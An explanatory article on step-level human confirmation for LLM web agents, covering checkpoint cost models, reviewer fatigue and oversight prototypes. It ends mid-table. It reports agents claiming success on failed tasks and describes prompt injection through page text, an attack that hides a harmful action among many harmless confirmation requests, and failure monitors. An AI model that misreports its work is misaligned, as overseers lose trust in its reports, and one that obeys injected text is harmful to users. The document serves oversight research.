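# Step-level human oversight of LLM web agents: confirming each action before it is taken, and when this slows users down

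## What it means for a web agent to ask before each step

A web agent is a program built on a large language model (LLM) that carries out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and navigating. Web agents are a type of computer-use agent, a program that operates any software through its screen. Some web agents work through a whole task alone and hand over the result. Others use step-level confirmation, which means they propose one action, wait for the user to agree, carry it out and propose the next. This lets the user stop a mistake before it happens, but the user has to be there to answer questions throughout the task. Designers have tried many arrangements between step-level confirmation and no supervision.

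### Where the question goes

Every web agent runs a loop. It reads the current page, from a screenshot or from the page's underlying code; the model chooses an action; the browser executes it; the page changes, and the agent reads it again. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, put this into a formula for a browser extension that a person and an LLM operate together. At step $t$ the web page is in some state $s_t$, of which the agent gets an observation $o_t$. A policy $\pi$, meaning whatever rule picks the actions, then gives

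$$a_t = \pi(t, o_t, a_{0:t-1}),$$

so the choice depends on what is visible now and on every action so far. Executing $a_t$ leads to a new state and a new observation, and the loop runs until the agent outputs a stop action or reaches a limit on steps. The formula has the same form whether the LLM or the person supplies the action, which is why the two can alternate within one task.

The user confirms an action after the model chooses it and before the application executes it. In Google's instructions for developers, the application sends the model a screenshot and the user's request, and the model returns a proposed click or keystroke. A safety system may label the proposal as allowed, blocked, or needing confirmation. If it needs confirmation, Google Cloud's *Computer use* guide tells developers to run the action only if the user agrees, then take a new screenshot and repeat the process.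 If the user refuses, the application can end the task or report the refusal to the model, which may try something else.

The stop therefore sits in the software around the model, which Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the harness. This matters because a model can write "shall I go ahead?" and then act without waiting for a reply. *PrefIx* (2026), a framework for fitting agents to their users' preferences, addresses this in the agent's instructions, which require the agent to request authorization through an explicit call. The call ends the current step, and the agent may not run any task action until the user replies.

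Web agents differ in what they show the user and how the user can respond. CowPilot, a browser extension, highlights the button or field that the agent means to use and briefly explains why. The user can allow the action, reject it, or pause the agent and take over the browser. Pressing "resume" hands control back, and the agent continues with the user's clicks in its history. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used CowPilot to record people's interventions because it lets them step in at any moment and as often as they like. Magentic-UI, a prototype built at Microsoft and described in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), also lets the user rewrite the agent's plan or type a correction. In its strictest setting, the user has to press "Accept" or "Deny" for every action, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered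 web agent*.

Designs also differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. CowPilot shows a proposed action for at most five seconds, then executes it unless the user objects. Huq and colleagues chose this so that users wouldn't have to approve every step. Under strict step-level confirmation, the agent waits for approval. If the user looks away for ten seconds, this delays the task by ten seconds, whereas CowPilot executes the action before the user can object.

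### One hotel booking, five designs

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a hotel room from July 4. The agent might do it in ten steps:

1. open a booking site
2. enter the city
3. choose the check-in date
4. choose the check-out date
5. start the search
6. filter the results by price
7. open one hotel's page
8. select a room
9. fill in the guest's name and contact details
10. press the button that books and pays

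The third step can go wrong in a way that has happened in practice. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The agents' most frequent error was performing a different action from the one they listed. In a travel task, the list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9 selected. For this error at the third step, the table shows how often each design would ask the user a question and when the user could first notice the wrong date.

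| Design | When the agent stops for the user | Questions | First chance to notice July 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level confirmation | Before every step | 10 | Before step 4, on the page |
| Checkpoints | After steps 5, 8 and 10 | 3 | After step 5 |
| Risk-gated confirmation | Before steps 9 and 10 | 2 | Before step 9 |
| Plan approval | Before step 1 | 1 | After payment |
| Confirm-at-end | After step 10 | 1 | After payment |

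Even with step-level confirmation, the user catches this error one step late. The proposal for step 3 was correct, and a user who read it would have been right to approve it. The error first appeared on the next page, so the user has to check that page as well as the next proposal. Plan approval, in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent starts, does no better than a check at the end, because the plan also contained the right date.

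A checkpoint is a chosen point in the task where the agent stops so that the user can check the work so far. Deciding where to put checkpoints is a design problem, and the positions in the table are only one sensible guess. Risk-gated confirmation instead requires the agent to ask before risky kinds of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an example, though its agents write code and run scientific workflows and are not web agents. They may read logs and documentation freely, but they must ask before changing anything outside the user's own directories. They must also ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. A hotel-booking agent that followed this pattern would search freely and stop before sending personal data or paying. The weakness is that the agent doesn't ask before actions that seem harmless, such as the click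 on a date that ruined the booking in the example.

Real systems often combine these designs. Magentic-UI has the user approve a plan and asks again before actions it classes as irreversible. The user can take over at any time and can trace the finished result back through the agent's actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such strategies by how the user delegates the work and how closely the user stays engaged while it runs. These two dimensions are more useful than a single scale from "manual" to "automatic" because a user who approves a plan may then watch the agent closely or not at all.

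In all five designs the agent does the clicking, whereas a guide leaves it to the user. The guide displays the next step ("choose July 4 in the calendar"), waits until the user has done it, then reads the page and displays the following step. *PegasusAI Studio* has a setting like this, "assist", in which the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. In its "approve" setting, the agent applies the changes itself and asks for confirmation of the riskier ones. A guide can look like an agent that asks before each step, since both advance one step at a time at the user's pace. But with a guide the user has to perform each step and cannot just approve it, so the guide only saves them the work of figuring out what to do.

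### How large a step is

The number of questions, ten in this case, depends on what counts as a step. Entering the city may take a click on the field, some typing and a click on a suggestion. Choosing the first date may mean opening a calendar, moving it to July and clicking on a day. An agent that asked before every such action would ask about twenty times during the booking, while one that grouped them into "search", "choose a room" and "book" would ask three times.

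Systems differ in what they count as a step. When Huq and colleagues tried CowPilot on 27 short tasks, a step was a single click, text entry or similar, and a task took roughly five to ten steps. In *WebChallenger* (2026), a web agent that works alone, one "action" can be a compound workflow of several browser operations, and the agent can chain a few follow-up actions on the same page before it processes the full page again. If that agent had to ask before each action, one approval could cover several browser operations. Magentic-UI groups the clicks for each step of its plan under a banner that folds them away. *PrefIx* includes "batch" confirmation, a single approval for a group of related actions, among the user preferences it defines.

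*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of failures that users reported when they delegated work to agents, recommends that interfaces organize an agent's activity by goals and sub-goals, and that users intervene by changing the terms of the task while it runs instead of approving individual actions. Asking about larger units means fewer questions, and probably more sensible ones, since few people have an opinion about a click on a calendar arrow. But each approval also covers more. In their survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an action that combines many small ones carries wider authority, so each mistake does more harm. Step 10 is the smallest action in the hotel example, but the survey adds that size is a poor measure of danger, because one click can confirm something destructive.

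### Why ask at all

An early error can make later steps wrong too. Once the agent has searched from July 9, the list of hotels, the room and the price are all for the wrong dates. In Zhou and colleagues' account of agents, every state after a wrong action counts as wrong until somebody corrects that action. This is slightly overstated, since a price filter survives a change of date, but it fits bookings well enough. Finding the wrong step afterwards also takes work. Zhou and colleagues' participants usually scanned the whole history and then went through it again from the beginning. In three of eight runs of a cooking game, they noticed a problem but never found the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

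According to a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, listed on the Social Science Research Council's site, intervention depends on knowledge, visibility and control as well as good timing, so the user must be able to recognise a small divergence before it grows. A user who does not notice that the calendar shows the 9th will not catch the error, even if the agent asks ten times.

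Some actions cannot be undone. Chen, Liu and colleagues observe that a mistake in a chat usually remains text, whereas in live software the same mistake can delete a file or move money. Magentic-UI asks before clicking a button with side effects, and even before closing a tab. Irreversibility is a strong reason to stop before step 10 but hardly a reason to stop before step 6. Taken alone, it favours risk-gated confirmation over asking every time.

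Users also have preferences they haven't stated. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. If the agent asks for approval of its plan, the user can correct this before it acts. Other preferences emerge later. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and in two trials this kind of ambiguity kept participants from identifying an error. People may not know how much they would pay for a nearby station until they see two hotels side by side. Stopping for confirmation during the search could let them settle this, which approving a plan beforehand cannot do.

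Asking before each step can also give a person the chance to catch prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file that tries to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Web agents are exposed to it because, as Chen, Liu and colleagues describe, the user's wishes, ordinary page content and an attacker's text can all arrive in the same stream of observations. A hotel review might contain a line telling the agent to enter the guest's details on another site. If the agent falls for it, a confirmation lets the user see that the action has nothing to do with the booking. Microsoft Research tested Magentic-UI on its own scenarios with injected instructions and fake login pages, and found that the agent refused, stopped to ask, or failed because it ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords. The attacks failed, but the tests were preliminary and did not measure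 how much asking contributed alongside the other two defences.

The last reason to ask before each step concerns the user's learning rather than the agent's mistakes. Someone who wants to learn an unfamiliar form or website learns little from a finished result. They might learn something by watching the agent propose each step, though a guide that has them perform each step themselves seems better suited to this.

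### Attention and waiting

Step-level confirmation takes up the user's attention, because they must read the proposal, look at the page and decide, and it leaves the agent idle until they answer. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose each decision takes six seconds. A user who watches throughout spends a minute on the ten questions of the hotel booking, and the agent idles for that same minute. A user who goes to make lunch after step 3 and returns twenty minutes later still spends only a minute on the questions, but the booking takes twenty minutes longer.

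Asking fewer or clearer questions saves attention but does little for a user who is away at lunch. That user needs a notification, or a rule like CowPilot's that lets the agent proceed after a few seconds. Magentic-UI lets the user run several tasks at once, with an indicator beside each showing whether it needs input. One idle agent then matters less because the others are still working. But overseeing several agents takes more attention, and Mozannar and colleagues name people's capacity to do this as the main limit on the idea.

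An approval can also go out of date during a long wait. Web pages can change without the agent doing anything, and Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that even a short delay between reading a screen and acting on it can make an action fail. Waiting for a person lengthens that delay from a fraction of a second to minutes. A room that was free when the agent asked may be taken by the time the user approves, so after a long wait the agent should read the page again before it clicks.

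An agent that asks less often does not necessarily free the user from watching it. Most of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tried in 2025 ran to the end without a check. Six of their eight participants said that being able to take control left them unsure when to look, and anyone who wanted to catch an error as it happened had to keep watching. Participants were no happier with checking every step, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." Frequent questions can also cause approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after approving many similar requests.

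### The argument before web agents

The disagreement over how much to delegate to software is older than LLMs. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects and each action is quick, small and reversible. His chief concern was responsibility. He held that people are willing to take responsibility for the outcome when they can predict what a system will do, and that talk of "intelligent" agents obscures who is accountable.

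Maes replied that the web was too large and disorderly for anyone to handle by hand, and that overloaded people delegate because they have no other choice. She accepted that someone who never repairs a car never learns how, but said that such a person would rather learn other things. She was content to leave the details to the mechanic as long as the job came out more or less right. Yet she also insisted that "users must never feel out of control", and Shneiderman welcomed her closing slide on understanding and control as one he might have written himself.

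Most of the agents Maes described made suggestions, and she said she had picked applications where errors, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm. Booking and paying for a hotel is not such an application. Her closest example to it was Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their users. A seller could tell the agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent would negotiate the sale. The user set these limits once, much as in plan approval.

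Two years later, in 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative design, the user and the system can each take the lead at different points in a task. Citing Horvitz, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, distinguish mixed-initiative systems, which regulate who acts, when, and how forcefully, from systems that predict what a user will need and from autonomous systems that commit to a goal and pursue it. Horvitz's system, LookOut, read incoming email, estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft.

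He recognises both drawbacks of confirmation. One of his twelve principles has the system resolve its uncertainty through dialogue while weighing "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly", and he notes elsewhere that delay makes automation less valuable. He also wanted unwanted offers to be easy to dismiss. If the user ignored LookOut's question, it apologised and withdrew, the opposite of CowPilot's five-second rule. Step-level confirmation is a more rigid version of this design, because the agent asks before every step, however certain it is. LookOut asked only at intermediate levels of certainty, when asking had a higher expected utility than either acting or doing nothing.

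## Models of when a check saves more time than it costs

LookOut's choice between acting, asking and doing nothing rests on a short calculation. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. If $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user has the goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when the user doesn't, the expected utility of acting is

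$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G).$$

The formulas for asking the user and for doing nothing have the same form, but each uses its own two values. The program chooses the option with the highest result.

As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7. If $p$ is the probability that the user wanted the action, doing nothing is best when $p$ is below about 0.17, acting is best above about 0.88, and asking is best in between. In hindsight, asking is never ideal, because a user who wanted the appointment would rather have seen it open at once, and a user who didn't would rather have seen nothing. Asking is still best for intermediate values of $p$ because it is only 0.1 worse than the ideal choice in either case, while acting wrongly is 0.8 worse and doing nothing wrongly is 0.6 worse.

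The thresholds depend on the user's situation. The threshold for acting should be higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm. LookOut let users enter the values or set the two thresholds directly.

### Asking before one irreversible action

A web agent already has the user's request, so the main uncertainty is whether its next action serves that request. Let $p$ now be the probability that the action is right, $L$ the loss if a wrong action goes through, $c$ the cost of asking, and $d$ the chance that the user notices an error when asked. Acting without asking loses $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$, and the errors that the user overlooks still lose $(1-p)(1-d)L$. Asking is therefore the cheaper option when

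$$c < (1-p)\,d\,L.$$

If a wrong booking loses 200 dollars, the agent gets the last step of the hotel booking right 98% of the time, and the user notices half of its errors, asking before that step saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 dollars. A ten-second check costs about 8 cents for someone whose time is worth 30 dollars an hour. The check would still be worth making if the user noticed only one error in forty. If the user notices half the errors, skipping the check would be better only if the agent were right more than 99.9% of the time.

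Now suppose the agent is about to scroll down the page. If it scrolls too far, scrolling back takes perhaps two seconds, which is worth less than 2 cents. Even if the agent were certain to scroll too far and the user certain to notice, the check would cost five times as much as the mistake. By this formula, asking before every action is hard to defend, and risk-gated confirmation looks about right.

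The click on July 9 is harder to classify. If the user spots the wrong date on the next page, fixing it takes a few seconds. If nobody checks until after the payment, the mistake may cost the full 200 dollars. So $L$ depends on when somebody next checks, which a formula for a single action can't include. The formula also assumes that the user never refuses a correct action, and that $c$ and $d$ stay the same however many questions came before.

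### Errors that spread through a task

Zhou and colleagues built a model of multi-step tasks based on what eight participants did. Each participant supervised five tasks, which ran on the commercial agents Manus and ChatGPT Agent and on the Browser Use software. They checked every step of the first task and checked the other four only at the end. Seven participants disliked checking only at the end. Participants looked for an error in 35 of the 40 runs and had the agent correct one in 33.

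Most participants followed the same four steps, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The user compares the current screen with what they expected. If something is wrong, they look through the history for the first wrong action and tell the agent how to fix it, and the agent repeats everything from there. But two people who knew the cooking game well went straight to the likely mistake, and in two document tasks the participants downloaded the file and fixed it by hand.

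The model describes a task of $N$ steps. The agent performs step $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and after one wrong step the state stays wrong until the user intervenes. After each step, the system either executes the next one or asks the user to verify the current state. Let $T[i,j]$ be the expected remaining time if the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. Let $B_j$ be the smallest value of $T[j,k]$ over all possible next checks $k$, in other words the expected remaining time from a verified step $j$ under the best schedule. Then

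$$T[i,j] = t^{j}_{\text{confirm}} + Q\,B_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_m\,(H_m + B_{m-1}).$$

The user always pays for the confirmation. With probability $Q = p_{i+1} p_{i+2} \cdots p_j$, all steps since the last check were right and the task continues from step $j$. Otherwise the first error was at some step $m$, which has probability $F_m = p_{i+1} \cdots p_{m-1}(1-p_m)$. The agent then redoes steps $m$ to $j$, after the user has inspected every step from $i+1$ to $m$ and explained the correction. Together this takes

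$$H_m = \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{k}_{\text{redo}} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{k}_{\text{diagnose}} + t^{m}_{\text{correct}}.$$

The verified part of the task now ends at $m-1$, and the redone steps can go wrong again, so the term $B_{m-1}$ restarts the calculation from there.

A dynamic program finds the best schedule by working backwards from step $N$, where a check is compulsory. For each earlier step, it computes the expected time for every possible next check and keeps the check that gives the shortest time. The resulting list shows where the next check should come after any verified step. In one example, all the times are equal and the five steps have success probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after step 2 and after step 3, then let steps 4 and 5 both run before the final check. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program recalculates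 the schedule for the remaining steps.

Zhou and colleagues assume that outputs are clearly right or wrong and that an uncorrected error affects later steps. They also assume that the user doesn't know the task well, and so has to review the history from the start, and that once the user has verified a step, everything before it counts as correct.

### Two steps and ten steps by hand

The arithmetic below applies the recurrence to made-up two-step tasks, and Zhou and colleagues do not report these results. Confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds per step, and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. The arithmetic omits the first execution, which takes equally long under every schedule, and the time to explain a correction, which Zhou and colleagues found does not change where the checks belong.

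Let $p = 0.9$, and let $V$ be the expected time when one step remains unverified. The user confirms it, and one time in ten has to diagnose it, wait for the redo and start again:

$$V = 10 + 0.1\,(3 + 10 + V), \quad \text{so } V \approx 12.6.$$

Checking after each of the two steps takes twice this, about 25.1 seconds. Let $E$ be the expected time with a single check at the end:

$$E = 10 + 0.1\,(3 + 20 + E) + 0.09\,(6 + 10 + V), \quad \text{so } E \approx 16.5.$$

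The middle term is for an error at step 1, after which the agent repeats both steps. The last term is for a correct first step and a wrong second one. The single check is clearly faster, because there is usually no error to find and the user saves a confirmation. At $p = 0.5$, checking each step is slightly faster, taking 66 seconds compared with 67.5 seconds for checking once. The two times are equal at about $p = 0.54$.

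Longer tasks make a late discovery more expensive. The next table applies the same times to ten steps, as in the hotel booking.

| Chance that each step is right | Check every step | Check only at the end | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 102 s | 18 s | 18 s, after step 10 |
| 0.90 | 126 s | 96 s | 71 s, after steps 4, 7 and 10 |
| 0.70 | 199 s | 322 s | 172 s, after steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 |

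At 0.9, three checks take a little over half the time of ten and about a quarter less than one.

A rough formula gives nearly the same spacing without the dynamic program. With a check every $n$ steps, each step bears $t_{\text{confirm}}/n$ of confirmation time. Each step also fails with probability $1-p$, and a failure costs the diagnosis and redoing of about $n/2$ steps. The sum is smallest at

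$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,t_{\text{confirm}}}{(1-p)\,(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{redo}})}}.$$

With the times above, this gives a check about every 2 steps at $p = 0.7$, every 4 at 0.9 and every 12 at 0.99. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many checks.

### What the simulations found

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with random ones, in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. They simulated 5,000 runs for each setting in three domains: online shopping, image editing and the cooking game. Completion time followed a U-shaped curve as the number of checks increased. With very few checks, the agent had to redo a lot of work, and with checks at almost every step, the user spent too long confirming. Their schedule used the same number of checks as the best random schedule and took the same time or slightly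 less. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using roughly the right number of checks, and their exact placement adds a little.

The placement of checks should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others. In a 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues set the reliability of four middle steps to 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the steps before them and 0.95 for those after, and the best schedule put more checks in the middle. When they made each confirmation slower than the last, the checks spread out towards the end. The checks also spread out when errors were faster to diagnose or steps were faster to redo, since finding an error late then wastes less time.

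They also varied the reliability of all 16 steps together. At 0.70 or below, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step. The number of checks began to fall quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check was left. The published curve has somewhat more frequent checks than the ten-step table, where the best schedule at a reliability of 0.7 has a check every second step. With those times, checking every step is best under the recurrence as printed only when reliability is below about 0.54. In both calculations, higher reliability means fewer checks, and at 0.99 a single check is best for tasks of this length.

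However, the result for 0.99 depends on the task's length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 16 steps without an error in 85% of runs, but 100 steps in 37%. The 100-step task needs about eight checks if the user checks about every 12 steps.

Some of the model's simplifications favour checking. It assumes that a user who checks always sees the error, although the participants missed an error in five of 40 runs. It also assumes that agents never repair their own mistakes. And it counts a second of waiting for the agent the same as a second of reading, so it overstates the loss for a user who does something else during a redo. Such a user should check less often if returning to the screen is easy.

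A more serious problem is that the model assumes every error can be undone in some number of seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. This would combine their schedule, which places checks at intervals to keep errors from spreading, with the rule for single actions, which would add a check before a payment. Their study of 48 people measured only the effect of the checks at intervals.

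### Where current agents sit on the curve

These models use the probability $p$ that an agent gets a single step right, but benchmarks usually report the share of tasks it completes. If errors were independent and none were repaired, the agent would complete a task of $N$ steps with probability $p^N$, so $p$ would be the $N$th root of the success rate.

In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a computer-use agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work that includes some browsing. The agent fully solved 80.3% of the tasks and took 6,883 actions, about 19 per task. That works out at a success rate of about 0.989 per step (the 19th root of 0.803). The true share of wrong clicks is probably higher than the 1.1% this implies, because the agent repaired some of them. In 45% of its successful runs, its written reasoning contained phrases such as "not working"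 or "different approach". Repaired errors matter little for a checking schedule, so 0.989 is the more useful figure.

Other systems do better on the same benchmark. The best reached 90.2% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), whereas the human reference score is 72.4%. So on short desktop tasks, good agents are near the right-hand end of Zhou and colleagues' curve, where one or two checks per task take the least time.

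Browser agents do worse when a website doesn't work as expected. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks twice, first on a normal copy of a website and then on a copy with one added difficulty, such as a temporary server error, a decoy record or a click that the page ignored. The success rate of the best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. People attempting 140 of the tasks for the first time were only slightly ahead on the normal sites, but their success rate fell less, from 76.4% to 66.4%. Newer versions of the models have since been released, and the gap may have narrowed.

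Live websites seem to be harder still. Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports on a benchmark in which agents must submit data on real sites, for instance to post a review. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also an older model, completed 33.3% of these tasks but scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

The table lists the checking intervals that the square-root formula gives for these rates, using the same times as above. Only the first row uses a measured number of steps. The other rows assume 20 steps, so their intervals are rough guides at best.

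| Tasks and source | Whole tasks completed | Implied reliability per step | Steps between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, Kumar and colleagues | 80.3% | 0.989 | about 12 |
| Normal copies of websites, Yin and colleagues | 72.1% | 0.984 | about 10 |
| Altered copies of websites, Yin and colleagues | 44.5% | 0.960 | about 6 |
| Live websites, Neurohive | 33.3% | 0.947 | about 5 |

None of these is close to the range where checking every step would save time. Even an agent that fails two out of three tasks on live sites gets about 95% of its steps right. The lower rows support using a few checkpoints.

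The same holds for the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, but that score includes credit for partly finished tasks, which can overstate how often an agent succeeds. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it, from a run with modified tasks and grading. If such a task took 100 steps, a 41.7% success rate would mean a reliability of about 0.991 per step, and the formula would still give seven or eight checks. Agents built on the leading models also leave an average of about four in ten tasks incomplete on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday office tasks with emails, calendars and spreadsheets, according to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

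The benchmarks may slightly overcount failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% were marked incorrectly, mostly because the automatic grader had rejected a valid solution. If that rate held for Kumar and colleagues' agent, about 60 of its 71 failures would be real, and the checking interval would hardly change.

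### When the agent reports success anyway

A user could save most of the confirmation time by reading the agent's closing message instead of the page, but only if the agent reliably reports its failures. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, 64 of the 71 failures ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The agent could also explicitly declare failure, but never did in about 9,100 calls. Of the runs that ended with a claim of success, 80.7% had succeeded, compared with 80.3% of all runs, so the claim was almost useless for judging whether a run had succeeded.

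Yin and colleagues found something similar in the browser. In 75% of their agents' failures on the altered sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Some of the alterations faked a successful server response while saving nothing, and agents failed 70% of those runs. A person who glanced at a "Saved" message could make the same mistake. To catch it, the user has to reopen the record and check for the change, which takes longer than the ten seconds in the examples above.

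The pattern extends beyond browsing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), coding agents operating simulated personal apps reported 75.8% of their failures as completed tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review sets of files left at least one unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs came with a misleading report. *OSWorld2.0* found that on long tasks agents skip verification and guess when they could ask the user. Newer models may make fewer misleading claims. On OpenAI's internal test for such claims, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

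An outside monitor can recover some of the missing information. CURA, which Kumar and colleagues built, tracks signs such as repeated actions, long outputs and unexpected screens, and raises an alarm when enough of them accumulate. At a setting that gave false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs, it flagged 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It flagged only 22% of failures in browser tasks, because those failures tended to be quick and to look normal. A web agent can therefore fail without reporting a problem or behaving oddly, which is a fair argument for checkpoints at fixed places.

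### A reviewer who gets tired

All the calculations so far assume that the user's attention is the same at the hundredth question as at the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. His model concerns coding agents, which run commands and edit files. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The probability that the reviewer judges correctly depends on $\ell$, the number of requests so far:

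$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of $C$ requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that he had labelled himself: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that should never run. He set penalties of 50 for letting a forbidden action through, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking a needless question. Under these penalties, the program should ask about almost everything if the reviewer never tires. If the reviewer does tire, the share of dangerous actions that slip through first falls as the program asks more often, then rises.

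| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through | The same when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. Turan simulated one harmful action hidden behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached roughly 100 actions, and with about 250 it worked as well as against the stricter program. For a web agent, the harmful action could come from prompt injection, and the reviewer would be more likely to miss it if the page first triggered many trivial confirmation requests.

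The U-shape follows from the assumed formula for $r(\ell)$, as Turan acknowledges. He did not fit the curve to real reviewers, so a designer can't use the numbers to decide how many questions are too many. The model assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which is too generous, and never recovers, even after a break, which is too harsh. The safest shares of 64% and 72% also come from a list in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas most steps in a hotel booking are harmless. The labels are open to dispute too. Turan had a language model judge the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about rules), and the three sets of judgments agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement.

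Still, if real users tire in anything like this way, the cost of a question includes its effect on later ones. A user with a capacity of 25 who books four hotels in a row with step-level confirmation reaches the fourth payment at question 40, when reliability has fallen to 70%. With risk-gated confirmation, which asked two questions per booking, the same payment is question 8 and the user is still fresh. Past the capacity, each extra question before a payment lowers the chance of catching an error by two percentage points. Using the earlier figures of a 2% chance of error and a 200-dollar loss, that costs 0.02 × 0.02 × 200 dollars, or 8 cents. The ten seconds spent on the question also cost 8 cents, so including fatigue doubles the cost of asking about a scroll.

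## Prototypes in which user and agent share the browsing

In the models above, the user only checks the agent's work. Three research prototypes also let the user do part of it. In CowPilot, a person can take over individual clicks from the agent. In Magentic-UI, the user and the agent write a plan together, and either can carry out parts of it. In Cocoa, the user decides who will do each step of a plan. Cocoa is a document editor for scientists and doesn't operate a browser, but its builders' argument against step-by-step approval also applies to web agents.

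### CowPilot, where silence counts as consent

The formula for choosing an action in the first section had a single policy $\pi$. Huq and colleagues use two, $\pi_L$ for the language model and $\pi_H$ for the person, and at each step one of them supplies the action:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_H(t, o_t, a_{0:t-1}) & \text{if the user has taken over} \\ \pi_L(t, o_t, a_{0:t-1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

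The agent starts and, under its five-second rule, keeps going until the user rejects a proposal or pauses. The extension then records what the user does on the page until they press "resume".

Browsers report the user's actions as raw events, such as key presses and mouse movements. CowPilot passes these events to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which converts them into the types of action the agent uses (clicking, hovering, typing, scrolling and going to an address). For example, it combines a dozen key presses in a search box into one text entry and removes a stray mouse movement. Huq and colleagues give no error rate for this conversion. If GPT-4o left out an important click, the agent would resume with an inaccurate record of what the user had just done.

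When the task ends, the agent marks it as finished or failed, and the user can overrule that judgment. Besides the success rate, CowPilot reports five measures of collaboration: the agent's steps, the user's steps, their total, the number of interventions, and the share of tasks completed with the agent taking the last step. One intervention can cover several steps, because it lasts until the user hands back control.

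Huq and colleagues tried this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on self-hosted copies of websites. The tasks covered five shopping, social and technical sites. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users, and the study also included runs by a person without the agent. The table gives averages per task.

| Who did the task | Model | Success rate | Agent's steps | Person's steps | Interventions |
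|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | GPT-4o | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
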